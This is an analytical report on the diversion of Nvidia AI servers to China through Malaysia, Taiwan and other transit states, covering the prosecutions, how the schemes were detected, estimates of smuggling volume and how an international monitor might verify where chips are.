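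The government came under new pressure in November 2026, as Washington prepared to require licences for chip exports to Malaysia. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. Six days later, a deputy minister told Parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs and other agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The need for this review suggests that the 2025 inquiry had left a lot unresolved.

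Malaysia has mixed incentives to investigate. It needs to convince Washington that it can police the chip trade, but finding that thousands of chips had already left the country could put its data centre industry at further risk.

### The permit rule

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting advanced US-origin AI chips to notify the trade ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days in advance. It introduced the rule under US pressure, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

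The rule relies on the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Investigators have used Section 12 of that law, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) describes the section as dealing with "unlisted items and restricted activities".

Malaysia was able to act quickly by using an existing provision, but this could make prosecutions harder. The Act defines restricted activities mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction, and a defendant could argue that chips for an internet company are unrelated to such weapons. The defendant could also dispute whether a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan is "of US origin". Malaysian courts do not appear to have ruled on either point.

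### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Customs officers have announced two large seizures since the rule took effect, both in 2026.

| | June seizure | October seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of seizure | June 5 | October 15 |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Stated value | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | RM49.5 million (about $12 million) |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electric components |
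| Destination | Another Asian country, not named | Another Asian country, not named |

The June servers were in the airport's free commercial zone. Goods in such a zone have not formally entered the country, so traders can regroup and redirect them without paying local duties (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). The permit rule still applies there because it covers transit as well as ordinary exports.

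Customs detained one suspect over the June shipment, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reported that officials said in October they were closing in on a syndicate suspected of smuggling chips through the airport. Nobody appears to have been charged under the rule so far.

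Officials have not named the chips or said why officers chose to open these boxes. The stated values come to about $180,000 per server in June and $400,000 in October, so the second shipment probably held newer chips or more of them. Popular AI (2026) stressed in *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* that the authorities had withheld the October destination and alleged only a false declaration and a missing authorisation.

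The false labels make an ordinary delivery to a Thai or Vietnamese data centre less likely, but they don't identify the buyer or prove that both shipments were going to China. Customs can hold the servers without identifying the buyer, because the suspected offence is moving them without the required permission.

### How Flying Tiger allegedly got 130 servers

On August 24, 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted eight people for breach of trust and forgery. It charged a ninth person in a related embezzlement case. The alleged scheme centred on Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server sales company that ordered 130 Supermicro servers containing B300 GPUs.

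According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), the eight worked at several points in the supply chain:

- Chang, a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office
- Lin and Wang, sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch
- Lu, chief executive of Albatron, a Supermicro distributor
- Tsai, a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data centre space
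- Yu, head of a customs clearance company
- another man named Wang, who ran a trading company
- Chen, president of Flying Tiger

A second man named Chen, who allegedly controlled Flying Tiger, is still at large and has not been indicted.

Buyers of these servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, provide documents about the end user, and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Supermicro also had to inspect the site. Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist, although the prosecutors have not disclosed how. It told the manufacturers that it would install the servers in space rented from Chief Telecom in Taiwan.

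Prosecutors say the defendants knew that Chief Telecom did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers. A B300 server with eight GPUs can draw roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need about 1.8 megawatts, excluding cooling, and an engineer could have checked before delivery whether the site could supply that.

Chang instead emailed senior people at Nvidia to say the checks were complete and ask them to approve the order, according to *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026). Supermicro then agreed to the sale. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of hiding that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying for the servers.

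The email could be strong evidence because prosecutors can check its specific claim against the site's capacity. Chang might argue that Chief Telecom's staff or the buyer misled him. That would be hard to believe if he knew about the payments from China, but the published accounts do not include the messages or bank records that would prove he did.

葉 (2026), in *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*, reported that the group staged a fake server room in addition to the alleged false paperwork. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites. In the New York case, people outside the manufacturer allegedly prepared a warehouse to fool its auditors, whereas in the Keelung case, prosecutors say one of the people vouching for the site was an Nvidia manager.

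### Where the servers went

The servers were to be delivered in three stages of two, 64 and 64 units. The first buyer could not pay, so Lu allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer. For the second stage, the trading company's Wang allegedly brought in another Chinese buyer. Prosecutors say that Supermicro's Wang then hinted to his colleague Lin that he knew where the servers were going, and that Lin agreed to share the proceeds with him.

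| Alleged route | Servers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 | First and second |
| Directly to China | 16 | First and second |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 | Third |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | Third |

The evidence for these routes probably varies in strength. For the 16 servers sent directly, Taiwanese customs records could show that equipment left for China, even if the declarations misdescribed it. For the 50 servers that went through Indonesia, Taiwan's records would show only the first leg, so prosecutors would need messages, payments or foreign records to prove the rest. News reports of the indictment do not specify which of these prosecutors have.

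The missing Chen allegedly made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $287,000 each, which 王 describes as profit. Taiwan News put the servers' market value at about $316,000 each, so that profit would imply a price in China of around $600,000 each. That agrees with The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026), which reported that B300 servers had sold in China for roughly double their US price.

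### From a drug case to Nvidia's office

Investigators seem to have found the scheme partly by luck. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026) reported that the case grew out of a drug investigation. The Coast Guard's first press release, listed in the Coast Guard Administration's *偵防分署115年第2季刑事案件偵查不公開檢討情形* (2026), used a mahjong term for a lucky win to describe the discovery as a bonus from anti-smuggling work.

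Taipei Times (2026) credits customs officials with stopping the 56 servers after noticing irregularities in a shipment bound for Japan. Both accounts may be true, since a drug inquiry could have led the Coast Guard to someone in the freight business whose shipments customs then examined. One of the first three suspects shared a surname with the head of the customs clearance company.

On May 20, 2026, investigators searched 12 locations, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). A Coast Guard photograph from that day shows Supermicro servers in a Keelung warehouse. The 56 servers were still in Taiwan when prosecutors filed the indictment.

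The later searches moved up the supply chain. On June 29, investigators searched Supermicro's Taiwan headquarters, Albatron and Chief Telecom (王, 2026, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*). On July 24, they searched the Nvidia manager's office and home. A judge approved his detention, bringing the number of people held to seven (TechNews, 2026, *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見*).

Asia Times' *China’s H200 hunger drives Nvidia chip smugglers to Japan route* (2026) describes the New York case as involving a separate network. Both cases concern Supermicro servers and staff in Taiwan, but no published account connects the defendants. The Nvidia manager named Chang is not Ruei-Tsang Chang, the former Supermicro manager charged in New York.

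### The charges and the replies

Taiwan's prosecutors describe the conduct as illegal exports, but the reported charges are breach of trust and forgery. Taiwan has not matched the US restrictions on AI chips. According to Taipei Times, the case in May already rested on forgery under the Criminal Code, and the US rules were mentioned to show that the suspects knew the trade was restricted.

Forgery fits the false end-user documents. Breach of trust covers people who manage someone else's affairs and betray that duty for gain, which best fits the Nvidia and Supermicro employees. It also requires harm to the employer, which may be difficult to show because Supermicro sold the servers and was presumably paid. Prosecutors have said that the defendants increased the companies' compliance costs, which may be part of their argument for harm.

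Prosecutors are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for four of the defendants, including Chang, whom they accuse of evading questions and trying to shift blame. The published accounts do not include a response from him or his lawyer.

The only reported confessions concern the embezzlement case. Ho, a friend of Lin's, allegedly issued false invoices that helped divert about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) from Albatron. 王 reported that Ho and Lu admitted to this and cooperated, so prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them. Their admissions don't establish that the other defendants knew servers were going to China, and no court appears to have reached a verdict.

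Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees. Supermicro may well have helped, but investigators had been pursuing the scheme for more than a month before they searched its office. Prosecutors have not charged either company.

### What a transit state has to forbid

Police generally need to suspect an offence under their own law before they can search an office or detain anyone. Breaking an American export rule is usually not enough in a transit state (a country that goods pass through), but the local offence can be something other than exporting chips to China. Taiwan's investigators used laws against forgery and breach of trust to search the offices of Supermicro and Nvidia staff, and Singapore's police similarly relied on laws against fraud.

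Such laws apply only if someone lies or betrays an employer within their jurisdiction. Suppose a trader in another country buys the servers and sends them through Kuala Lumpur with papers that correctly list B300s bound for Shenzhen. Nobody has deceived a Malaysian company or official, so a fraud investigator would have little basis for a case. Customs could still stop the servers under the permit rule.

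The rule also makes smugglers choose between asking for permission, which reveals the shipment, and disguising it, which risks an inspection. The shippers in both airport cases allegedly disguised their goods, so officers could see that the contents didn't match the papers by opening a box. Before July 2025, declaring the goods accurately would have carried less risk.

The evidence investigators look for depends on the offence. Malaysia seized 102 servers, but officials have published almost nothing about who bought them or what the original seller was told. Prosecutors in Taiwan needed to prove who had lied to whom, so they had reason to examine emails, leases and the source of the money. If Malaysia wants to trace its seized servers back to a false end user, it will probably need help from the country where they were sold.

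Many countries will refuse to carry out a search at the request of foreign police if the conduct would not be a crime under their own laws. Malaysia's permit rule may therefore make it easier for Malaysian police to assist an American investigation of a new shipment. The rule is less likely to help with the servers that left Singapore in 2024, because moving them through Malaysia did not require a permit at the time.

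## How the diversions came to light

In five of the six American cases, prosecutors have not disclosed what first made investigators suspicious. Only the Atlanta case has a known early lead, an anonymous email. Court papers contain much more about the evidence agents gathered later, such as messages and payment records. A complaint only has to show probable cause, and Fox wrote that his complaint in the Houston case "does not set forth all my knowledge". Prosecutors may also want to protect an informant, an intelligence source, or a method that would stop working if smugglers knew about it.

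| Case | First clue | Main published evidence | Months from first shipment to first charge | Value alleged | Value seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Not disclosed | Phone messages, failed address check, customs examination | Up to 34 | Tens of millions of dollars | Not disclosed |
| Earthmade | Not disclosed | Email to a Malaysian official | About 33 to 44 | More than $300 million | None announced |
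| Tampa | Not disclosed | Payments from China, allegedly fake contracts | Up to 13 | $3.89 million in payments | 50 H200s, roughly $1.8 million |
| Atlanta | Anonymous email to BIS | Messages about an attempted export | No shipment; 29 from the first order | About $170 million for the first order | None |
| Houston | Not disclosed | Shipping records, undercover work, Hsu's guilty plea | About 11 | $160.8 million, including attempts | More than $50 million in goods and cash |
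| Supermicro | Not disclosed | Messages, surveillance video, Sun's guilty plea | About 21 to 26 | At least $510 million diverted; $2.5 billion bought | None announced |
| Singapore | Anonymous tip | Statements to suppliers, later sales of 917 servers | 15 from the first alleged lie | $390 million in transactions | About S$1 million; police also blocked the sale of a S$55 million house |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Drug inquiry or customs check | False site documents, alleged shipping routes | Not disclosed | 130 servers, roughly $41 million | 56 servers, roughly $18 million |

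Some of the delays are estimates because prosecutors gave only a year or a range of months. The Supermicro delay is measured from the start of shipments to Company-1 because the date of the first diversion to China is not public.

The Houston and Tampa cases have the shortest delays, and in both, agents stopped some of the hardware. The Earthmade case has the longest. Thirty months before the indictment, an alleged conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. If Malaysia passed the email on promptly, American investigators had a strong lead for more than two years, but they may have found the email only recently.

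### Tips and rewards

Anonymous tips led to the raids in Singapore and gave BIS an early lead in Atlanta. The Atlanta tipster sent screenshots of the alleged conspirators' private messages, which a customs officer or auditor could not have seen. Even so, prosecutors took about two years to file charges.

The Houston investigation also benefited from information that agents received about the New Jersey warehouse on May 10, 2025, though Fox wrote that they were already investigating the scheme by then. The warehouse's logistics company may have known little about the cargo, because orders from its Chinese client typically listed only the number of pallets and their weight and dimensions.

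In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects because of their tips, and protect them from retaliation by their employers. The bill does not appear to have become law. The Treasury already pays rewards on the same scale for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, so some people who report chip smuggling might qualify.

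The bill would probably attract more tips about manufacturers than about small resellers. Fortune reported that in February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Under the bill's percentages, an insider who exposed those shipments could have earned $25 million to $76 million. ALX had three known employees, and a company that small might have little money left to pay a fine.

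Rewards would also help only if investigators could follow up the extra tips. BIS already has more leads than its staff can handle. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports that some unnamed insiders also accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI for help. If the accusations are true, some leads from 2025 and 2026 may never have reached a prosecutor.

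### Sellers' compliance checks

The clearest success for a seller's checks was in Atlanta, where the order collapsed before any servers shipped.

Supermicro's checks on Company-1 were less successful. Its compliance team counted 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors say the inspectors saw dummies. The count may have hidden the loss of servers worth about $590 million at the Earthmade price.

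ALX and Hsu allegedly got past their suppliers' checks by naming false end users, and Hsu has since admitted his part. In Keelung, an Nvidia manager allegedly vouched for the false site himself. Compliance staff can ask for documents and visit a building, but they usually can't see a customer's bank account or private messages. Their employer also loses a sale if they refuse an order.

US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board, EconoTimes reported. Direct access to the board could help the officer stop sales to a customer favoured by senior executives, as critics suspect Megaspeed was.

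Even strict checks on new orders would miss some resales, because Nvidia may have no dealings with someone who buys its chips second-hand. After the Houston charges, an Nvidia spokesperson told Axios (*DOJ*, 2025) that millions of controlled GPUs were in use at "businesses, homes, and schools", and that the company would work with the government and customers to prevent second-hand smuggling.

### Customs examinations and hidden trackers

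Officers found controlled hardware in ALX's December 2024 shipment and in Hsu's shipment through Atlanta two months later. Customs also stopped 56 servers in Taiwan and 102 at Kuala Lumpur airport. In most of these cases, the goods had allegedly been misdescribed.

The authorities have not explained how they chose the ALX and Atlanta shipments for examination. The examinations could have been the first clue if officers picked the shipments at random or noticed a problem in their papers, but not if investigators had told them which boxes to open. In Taiwan, it is unclear whether the drug inquiry or the customs check came first.

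Analysts can also look for suspicious exports in electronic filings, without opening any shipments. Fox explains that exporters must file for shipments worth $2,500 or more, so a shipment of data centre GPUs should leave a record. But a search for GPUs would have missed the Houston group's filings, because the group had declared the GPUs as adapters. Analysts would have had to notice something else, such as the blank export classifications or an unlikely destination.

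Location trackers can show where a correctly labelled shipment goes after it leaves port. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Its sources included two people with direct knowledge of the practice. People in the server trade told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro, usually hidden in the packaging and in one case inside the servers.

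Smugglers apparently knew that servers might contain trackers. According to Reuters, court papers in the ALX case include a message in which one alleged conspirator told another to check servers for them. The message suggests that the sender expected the US government to be interested in where the servers went, although an honest reseller might also remove a hidden device.

Prosecutors do not appear to have publicly cited tracker data in any of the cases in the table. Trackers may have provided some of the first clues that prosecutors have not disclosed, but there is no direct evidence of this. If agents had used a tracker in the Earthmade case, they might have learned from it that the servers had left Malaysia before anyone wrote to the official there.

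A tracker in the packaging would have been less useful against the alleged Supermicro scheme, because a logistics company moved the servers into unmarked boxes in Southeast Asia and might have left the tracker behind with the old packaging. A tracker inside the server would be harder to find, but it would still need power and a signal.

Agents also have to consider whether a court will admit the tracking data. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed agents to place a radio beeper in a container with the original owner's consent, but held that they needed a warrant to monitor it inside a private house. A manufacturer's consent may therefore be enough to install a tracker, but agents may still need a warrant to follow it into some places.

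### Visits by government officials

Investigators have not said what prompted the address check on ALX's declared customer in Singapore, so the check may have started the case or tested an existing suspicion.

BIS had already imposed the shipment hold when the Commerce Department visited Company-1, but the visit gave prosecutors new evidence of deception. The video of the label swapping dates from December 18, 2025, the day before the inspection, according to EconoTimes. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

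An inspection can be useful even if the equipment is missing, because people who expect an inspector may leave evidence when they try to hide the loss. In this case, though, the most revealing evidence came from a camera, and the inspector might have learned much less from the servers alone.

The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed also followed an earlier lead from Commerce's own monitoring. The department has not published the result of the visit.

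### Payments, phones and cooperating witnesses

Payment records appear in most of the American cases. Hsu's $1.5 million deposit is the clearest published example of a payment that matches a specific order.

BIS receives bank reports that could start such cases, although prosecutors have not said that any did. Banks see unusual transfers but often don't know what the money is for, so investigators need invoices or messages to connect a payment to a particular shipment. Freezing accounts can also keep money within reach of the courts, and EconoTimes reported that two of Sun's accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank are frozen.

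Messages on seized phones are better evidence of what people knew, but agents usually get the phones late. In the ALX and Atlanta cases, they obtained phones no more than about five weeks before the charges, so there may already have been a strong suspicion, with the messages giving prosecutors enough evidence to bring charges.

Cooperating witnesses can explain those messages and identify people who used false names. Hsu, Sun and two suspects in Taiwan have cooperated or agreed to do so, but none of them appears to have prompted the investigation of their own network.

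The informant at Benlin Yuan's company gave agents an early clue about the second batch of GPUs, in Virginia. The informant's evidence about Yuan came later. Hsu's cooperation could also have led to new cases that are still secret.

### The reported ruling on key evidence

EconoTimes reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five federal cases, but does not name the case or explain the judge's grounds. The article describes only four of the five cases, so the ruling may be in the fifth. No other published account appears to identify the ruling.

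The report could also be a mistaken description of Judge Kenneth Hoyt's short-lived order to disclose White House records in the Houston case. That order did not exclude any evidence.

If the ruling is real, it most likely came from Houston. In June, Gong and Yuan's trial was only days away, and Bloomberg Tax reported that several matters were still pending. Judges often settle disputes over evidence just before trial. The Earthmade indictment was only two months old when EconoTimes published its article. This is a guess based on timing, because a judge can rule on evidence much earlier.

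The effect of excluding evidence would depend on the grounds. If agents searched a phone unlawfully, the judge might exclude its messages and other evidence those messages led to. Generally, only a person whose own rights the search violated can ask for this exclusion, so prosecutors might still use the messages against someone else. If the judge instead excluded a statement as hearsay, prosecutors might be able to call the person who made it to testify.

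In the Atlanta case, border officers took Matthew Kelly's phone and searched it. Border officers have wider powers to search travellers than police have elsewhere, and the federal appeals court covering Georgia held in *United States v. Touset* (2018) that they can search electronic devices without any specific suspicion. Some other courts have set stricter limits, so prosecutors might find the same search harder to defend in another part of the country.

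Prosecutors can usually appeal before trial if a judge excludes important evidence. They can also proceed with their other evidence, so a defendant who wins such a ruling may still be convicted.

### How much of the smuggling has reached court

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known independent estimate of AI chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published by the Center for a New American Security in June 2025. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other public evidence, and had to make assumptions about unreported trade.

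Without the Supermicro case, the court cases add up to about 9,600 GPUs, or 7% of the median estimate for 2024. Earthmade's alleged $300 million trade would amount to about 8,500 GPUs at the price of its January 2024 order. Hsu's first order could have held 480, the two completed Tampa exports contained 400, and ALX bought at least 200. The total may be too high for 2024, since some of Earthmade's and ALX's trade took place in 2023 and some of the Tampa chips may have left in January 2025.

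Adding Company-1 changes the result enormously. Its $2.5 billion in purchases would represent about 71,000 GPUs at the same price, but prosecutors have not published how many it bought in each year or claimed that all of them reached China. A rough calculation might assign half of them to 2024:

| Chips counted for 2024 | Approximate number | Share of the 140,000 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ALX, Earthmade, Tampa and Houston | 9,600 | 7% |
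| The same, plus half of Company-1's purchases | 45,000 | 32% |
| The same, plus Singapore's 917 servers | 52,500 | 37% |

The last row is generous, because some of the sales took place in 2025 and Singapore's prosecutors have not alleged that the servers went to China. On these figures, criminal charges probably cover less than half of the chips smuggled in 2024, and perhaps less than a tenth.

The range of the independent estimate makes the share even less certain. The 9,600 chips in the first row would be 3% of the total if it was 300,000, and almost all of it if it was 10,000. But 10,000 is too low if even a quarter of the servers that the second row assigns to Company-1 reached China that year.

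The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened export controls that April. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China between late April and mid-May. If both figures are right, the network behind those shipments could account for as much as half of the newspaper's total, though that total is a minimum and the actual trade may have been much larger.

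Comparing dollar values is also difficult because smugglers charge a premium. B300 servers have sold in China for roughly double their US price, so an estimate based on Chinese sales contracts could be twice as high as one based on American invoices for the same machines. Counting chips avoids that problem but treats an old A100 as equal to a B300, which is many times more powerful.

Some published totals also mix completed exports with attempts. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up the Supermicro, Earthmade, Houston and Tampa cases to reach roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers, though Dennis notes that the figures measure slightly different things. His total includes all $160 million of Hsu's attempted and completed exports. Counting only the $50 million that investigators think reached China lowers the total to about $864 million. Counting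 all of Company-1's purchases, instead of the $510 million diverted, would raise the original total to nearly $3 billion.

These corrections cannot account for networks that investigators have not found. Gregory Kehoe, the chief federal prosecutor in Tampa, told Axelbank that he would be "naive" to think his case was an isolated incident. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because a smuggler who uses false labels and writes openly about China is easier to catch than one who uses a plausible data centre and keeps its papers consistent. An estimate scaled up from the known cases would therefore tend to undercount careful smugglers.

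## What an international monitor could obtain

An international monitor would mostly need to find out whether chips are where their owner says they are, which can take less evidence than a criminal conviction. Prosecutors need seized messages largely to prove that a defendant knowingly and wilfully broke the law, but a monitor could report that 50 servers are missing from a data centre in Malaysia without proving intent.

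The monitor would still depend on others for access. Some of the evidence in the cases was public, and companies or governments held more that they could have shared. Inspectors learned other things on visits that the host allowed. Police and courts used their legal powers to obtain the rest, including seized phones, most bank records and guilty pleas.

### The evidence by the power needed to get it

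Anyone can look up a company's address, age and declared business. Such a search would have cast doubt on Janford Realtor as a buyer of A100s, and on Hao Global, which had been dormant for a decade. But a monitor would first have needed to know that these companies were buying chips, and US export filings are confidential.

Commercial trade data is more useful for large flows. Journalists used import records to study the Thai company OBON and Megaspeed, and a monitor could probably have seen the same rises and falls in imports within months. Court papers are also public, but they come late. The U.S. Department of Justice announced its charges over servers diverted for "Megaspeed and its Customers" more than a year after BIS asked for a halt to shipments to Company-1.

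Companies and governments had better evidence, some of it years before prosecutors used it. If Malaysia had promptly given a monitor the March 2024 email about Earthmade's 27 servers, the monitor would have known about the alleged diversion 30 months before the indictment.

A monitor could also take tips. The person who sent BIS screenshots of the Atlanta messages could have sent them to an international body just as easily. Rewards might help. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to offer them, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, though the House still had to approve it (Senator Warner's office, 2026). A monitor could offer its own rewards, but only national law can protect a tipster from being fired.

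Relying on shared information is a weakness because its owner can refuse to share it. Even Singapore's police, who can compel evidence within the country, say they received little help with records about Supermicro. Nvidia did not tell the US government when it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

A monitor needs the consent of the site's owner, and usually of the host government, to visit a site, but the visit can happen as soon as the goods arrive, or even earlier. An officer found no such company at the address ALX had given for its Singapore customer, and did not need police powers to do so. In Taiwan, an engineer could have checked before delivery whether Chief Telecom had enough power for 130 servers.

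Even the police usually got messages from seized phones late. A monitor would have received them only if the United States shared them or prosecutors quoted them in court papers. Banks may share some payment records voluntarily, but US law generally forbids them to reveal that they have reported a customer as suspicious.

| Evidence | Could a monitor have had it? | Earliest realistic date |
|---|---|---|
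| Import figures for OBON | Yes, from trade data | Late 2024 |
| Email about Earthmade's 27 servers | If Malaysia had shared it | March 2024 |
| Serial numbers of Company-1's servers | If Supermicro had shared them | On delivery, from 2024 |
| Inspection of Company-1's warehouse | If Company-1 and the host state had agreed | On delivery, from 2024 |
| Messages on the ALX phones | Only from the US authorities or court papers | Late July 2025 |
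| Sun's guilty plea | Yes, from the court file | October 2026 |

Without compelled evidence, a monitor would have the most difficulty finding out where the chips went. In the Supermicro case, the Department of Justice relies partly on encrypted messages about delivery locations in China. A monitor could have discovered that Company-1's servers were missing, but it would have struggled to trace them in unmarked boxes. In the Houston case, however, shipping records showed that some of Hsu's GPUs went to Hong Kong and mainland China, and a carrier or customs service could have shared those records with a monitor.

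### What the UN panel on North Korea could do

The United Nations had a monitor with roughly these limits for 15 years. The Security Council set up the Panel of Experts on North Korea in 2009, under Resolution 1874, to assist the committee that oversees sanctions on the country. It had eight independent experts, whom the Secretary-General appointed in consultation with the committee, according to PISM's *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further*. (PISM is a Polish foreign policy institute.)

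Resolution 1874 told the panel to "gather, examine and analyze information" from states, UN bodies and "other interested parties", which could include companies. It also urged them all to supply any information they had. The panel could therefore write to a bank, shipping company or manufacturer to ask about a particular payment, ship or serial number. But it could not search an office or punish anyone for failing to reply, and many did not.

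UN guidance from 2006 asked sanctions experts to rely on documents they could verify and, where possible, on what they had seen themselves. Otherwise, it asked them to corroborate a claim with several independent sources. For shipments at sea, the experts could compare satellite images with the position signals that ships broadcast. This would help less with chips, because a satellite may show a data centre but can't show which GPUs are inside, and a pallet of servers leaves in an ordinary cargo plane.

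The panel sometimes obtained evidence that national authorities had seized. In July 2013 Panama stopped the North Korean ship *Chong Chon Gang* and found Cuban weapons, including two fighter jets, under more than 200,000 bags of sugar. Because Panama chose to share the evidence, the panel had papers from the ship within months. In 2014 it reported that they included instructions to load the sugar on top of the containers to hide them. Those instructions are about as incriminating as anything on the phones in the chip cases.

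In one of the panel's last investigations, members travelled to Ukraine in April 2024 and examined debris from a missile that had landed in Kharkiv. They concluded that it came from North Korea's Hwasong-11 series, but they could not independently determine who had launched it or from where. Similarly, an inspector who found a smuggled H100 could use its serial number to identify the chip and, with the seller's help, its first buyer, but not everyone who had handled it since.

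### How the panel ended

The panel's mandate needed regular renewal. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed a US draft resolution that would have extended the mandate to April 30, 2025, and China abstained, according to the United Nations. The experts stopped work on April 30, 2024 (Green, Gowan and Ungar, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, 2024).

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said the panel had served Western interests and spread "biased information", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. But the experts had also been looking into reports that Russia was obtaining North Korean weapons, which gave Russia a reason to want the panel gone.

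The sanctions remained legally binding and the committee still exists, but it has lost its investigators. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) said the committee might still have no chair when the Council discussed its work that month.

In October 2024, 11 countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. In its first report, the team wrote that the panel's end had left the world "without an effective international mechanism" to monitor violations.

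The second report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), on North Korean cyber operations and IT workers, drew on member states' submissions, private-sector intelligence and open sources, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). The UN panel used much the same kinds of material. The new team's members may share intelligence more freely because they don't have to show it to experts from Russia or China. But the team has no UN mandate, so companies and governments outside the group have less reason to answer its questions.

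The team also lacks the formal independence that the panel's experts had. The 11 governments released its second report in a joint statement from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. North Korea has called its work "illegal" and irrelevant to the United Nations, according to ThePrint's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). North Korea had rejected the UN panel's findings too, so its reaction is weak evidence of whether more neutral countries trust the team.

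A chip monitor could start with better information than either body. Nearly all advanced AI chips come through a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, counting suppliers of memory and chipmaking machines. If those governments required sales records, the monitor would know how many chips existed and who first bought them. The UN panel never had a comparable list of the goods it was looking for.

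### Testing servers instead of counting boxes

Even with a full list, inspectors need a way to tell real servers from fakes. Suppose a share *f* of the servers in a warehouse are fake, and an inspector picks *n* of them at random and tests each one. The chance that a single pick is real is 1 − *f*, so the chance that all *n* are real is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one fake is therefore about:

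1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If half the servers are fake, an inspector who tests seven has just over a 99% chance of finding at least one fake. The formula slightly understates this chance when the warehouse holds few servers, because each real server the inspector sets aside makes the next pick more likely to be fake.

| Share of servers that are fake | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Tests for a 99% chance |
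|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 7 |
| One in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| One in 100 | 299 | 459 |

Supermicro's team counted 2,107 servers at Company-1. If every unit was a dummy, as prosecutors suggest, a reliable test of one server would have exposed the deception, so the inspection failed because of the test, not the sample size. If *s* is the chance that a test recognises a fake and *f* is the share of servers that are fake, the chance of detecting at least one fake among *n* servers is 1 − (1 − *sf*)^*n*. Counting boxes and reading copied labels has an *s* of about zero against a good replica, so the chance of detection is also about zero, however many boxes the inspector counts.

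A much better test is to switch the server on and check the identity of its GPUs electronically. Nvidia's data centre GPUs from the H100 onwards contain a secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends a new random number, the GPU signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates. Someone with a hair dryer could move a serial number sticker to a dummy server, but they couldn't move the key. If a warehouse doesn't have enough electricity to run an AI server, the inspector could seal a few randomly chosen machines and take them somewhere that does.

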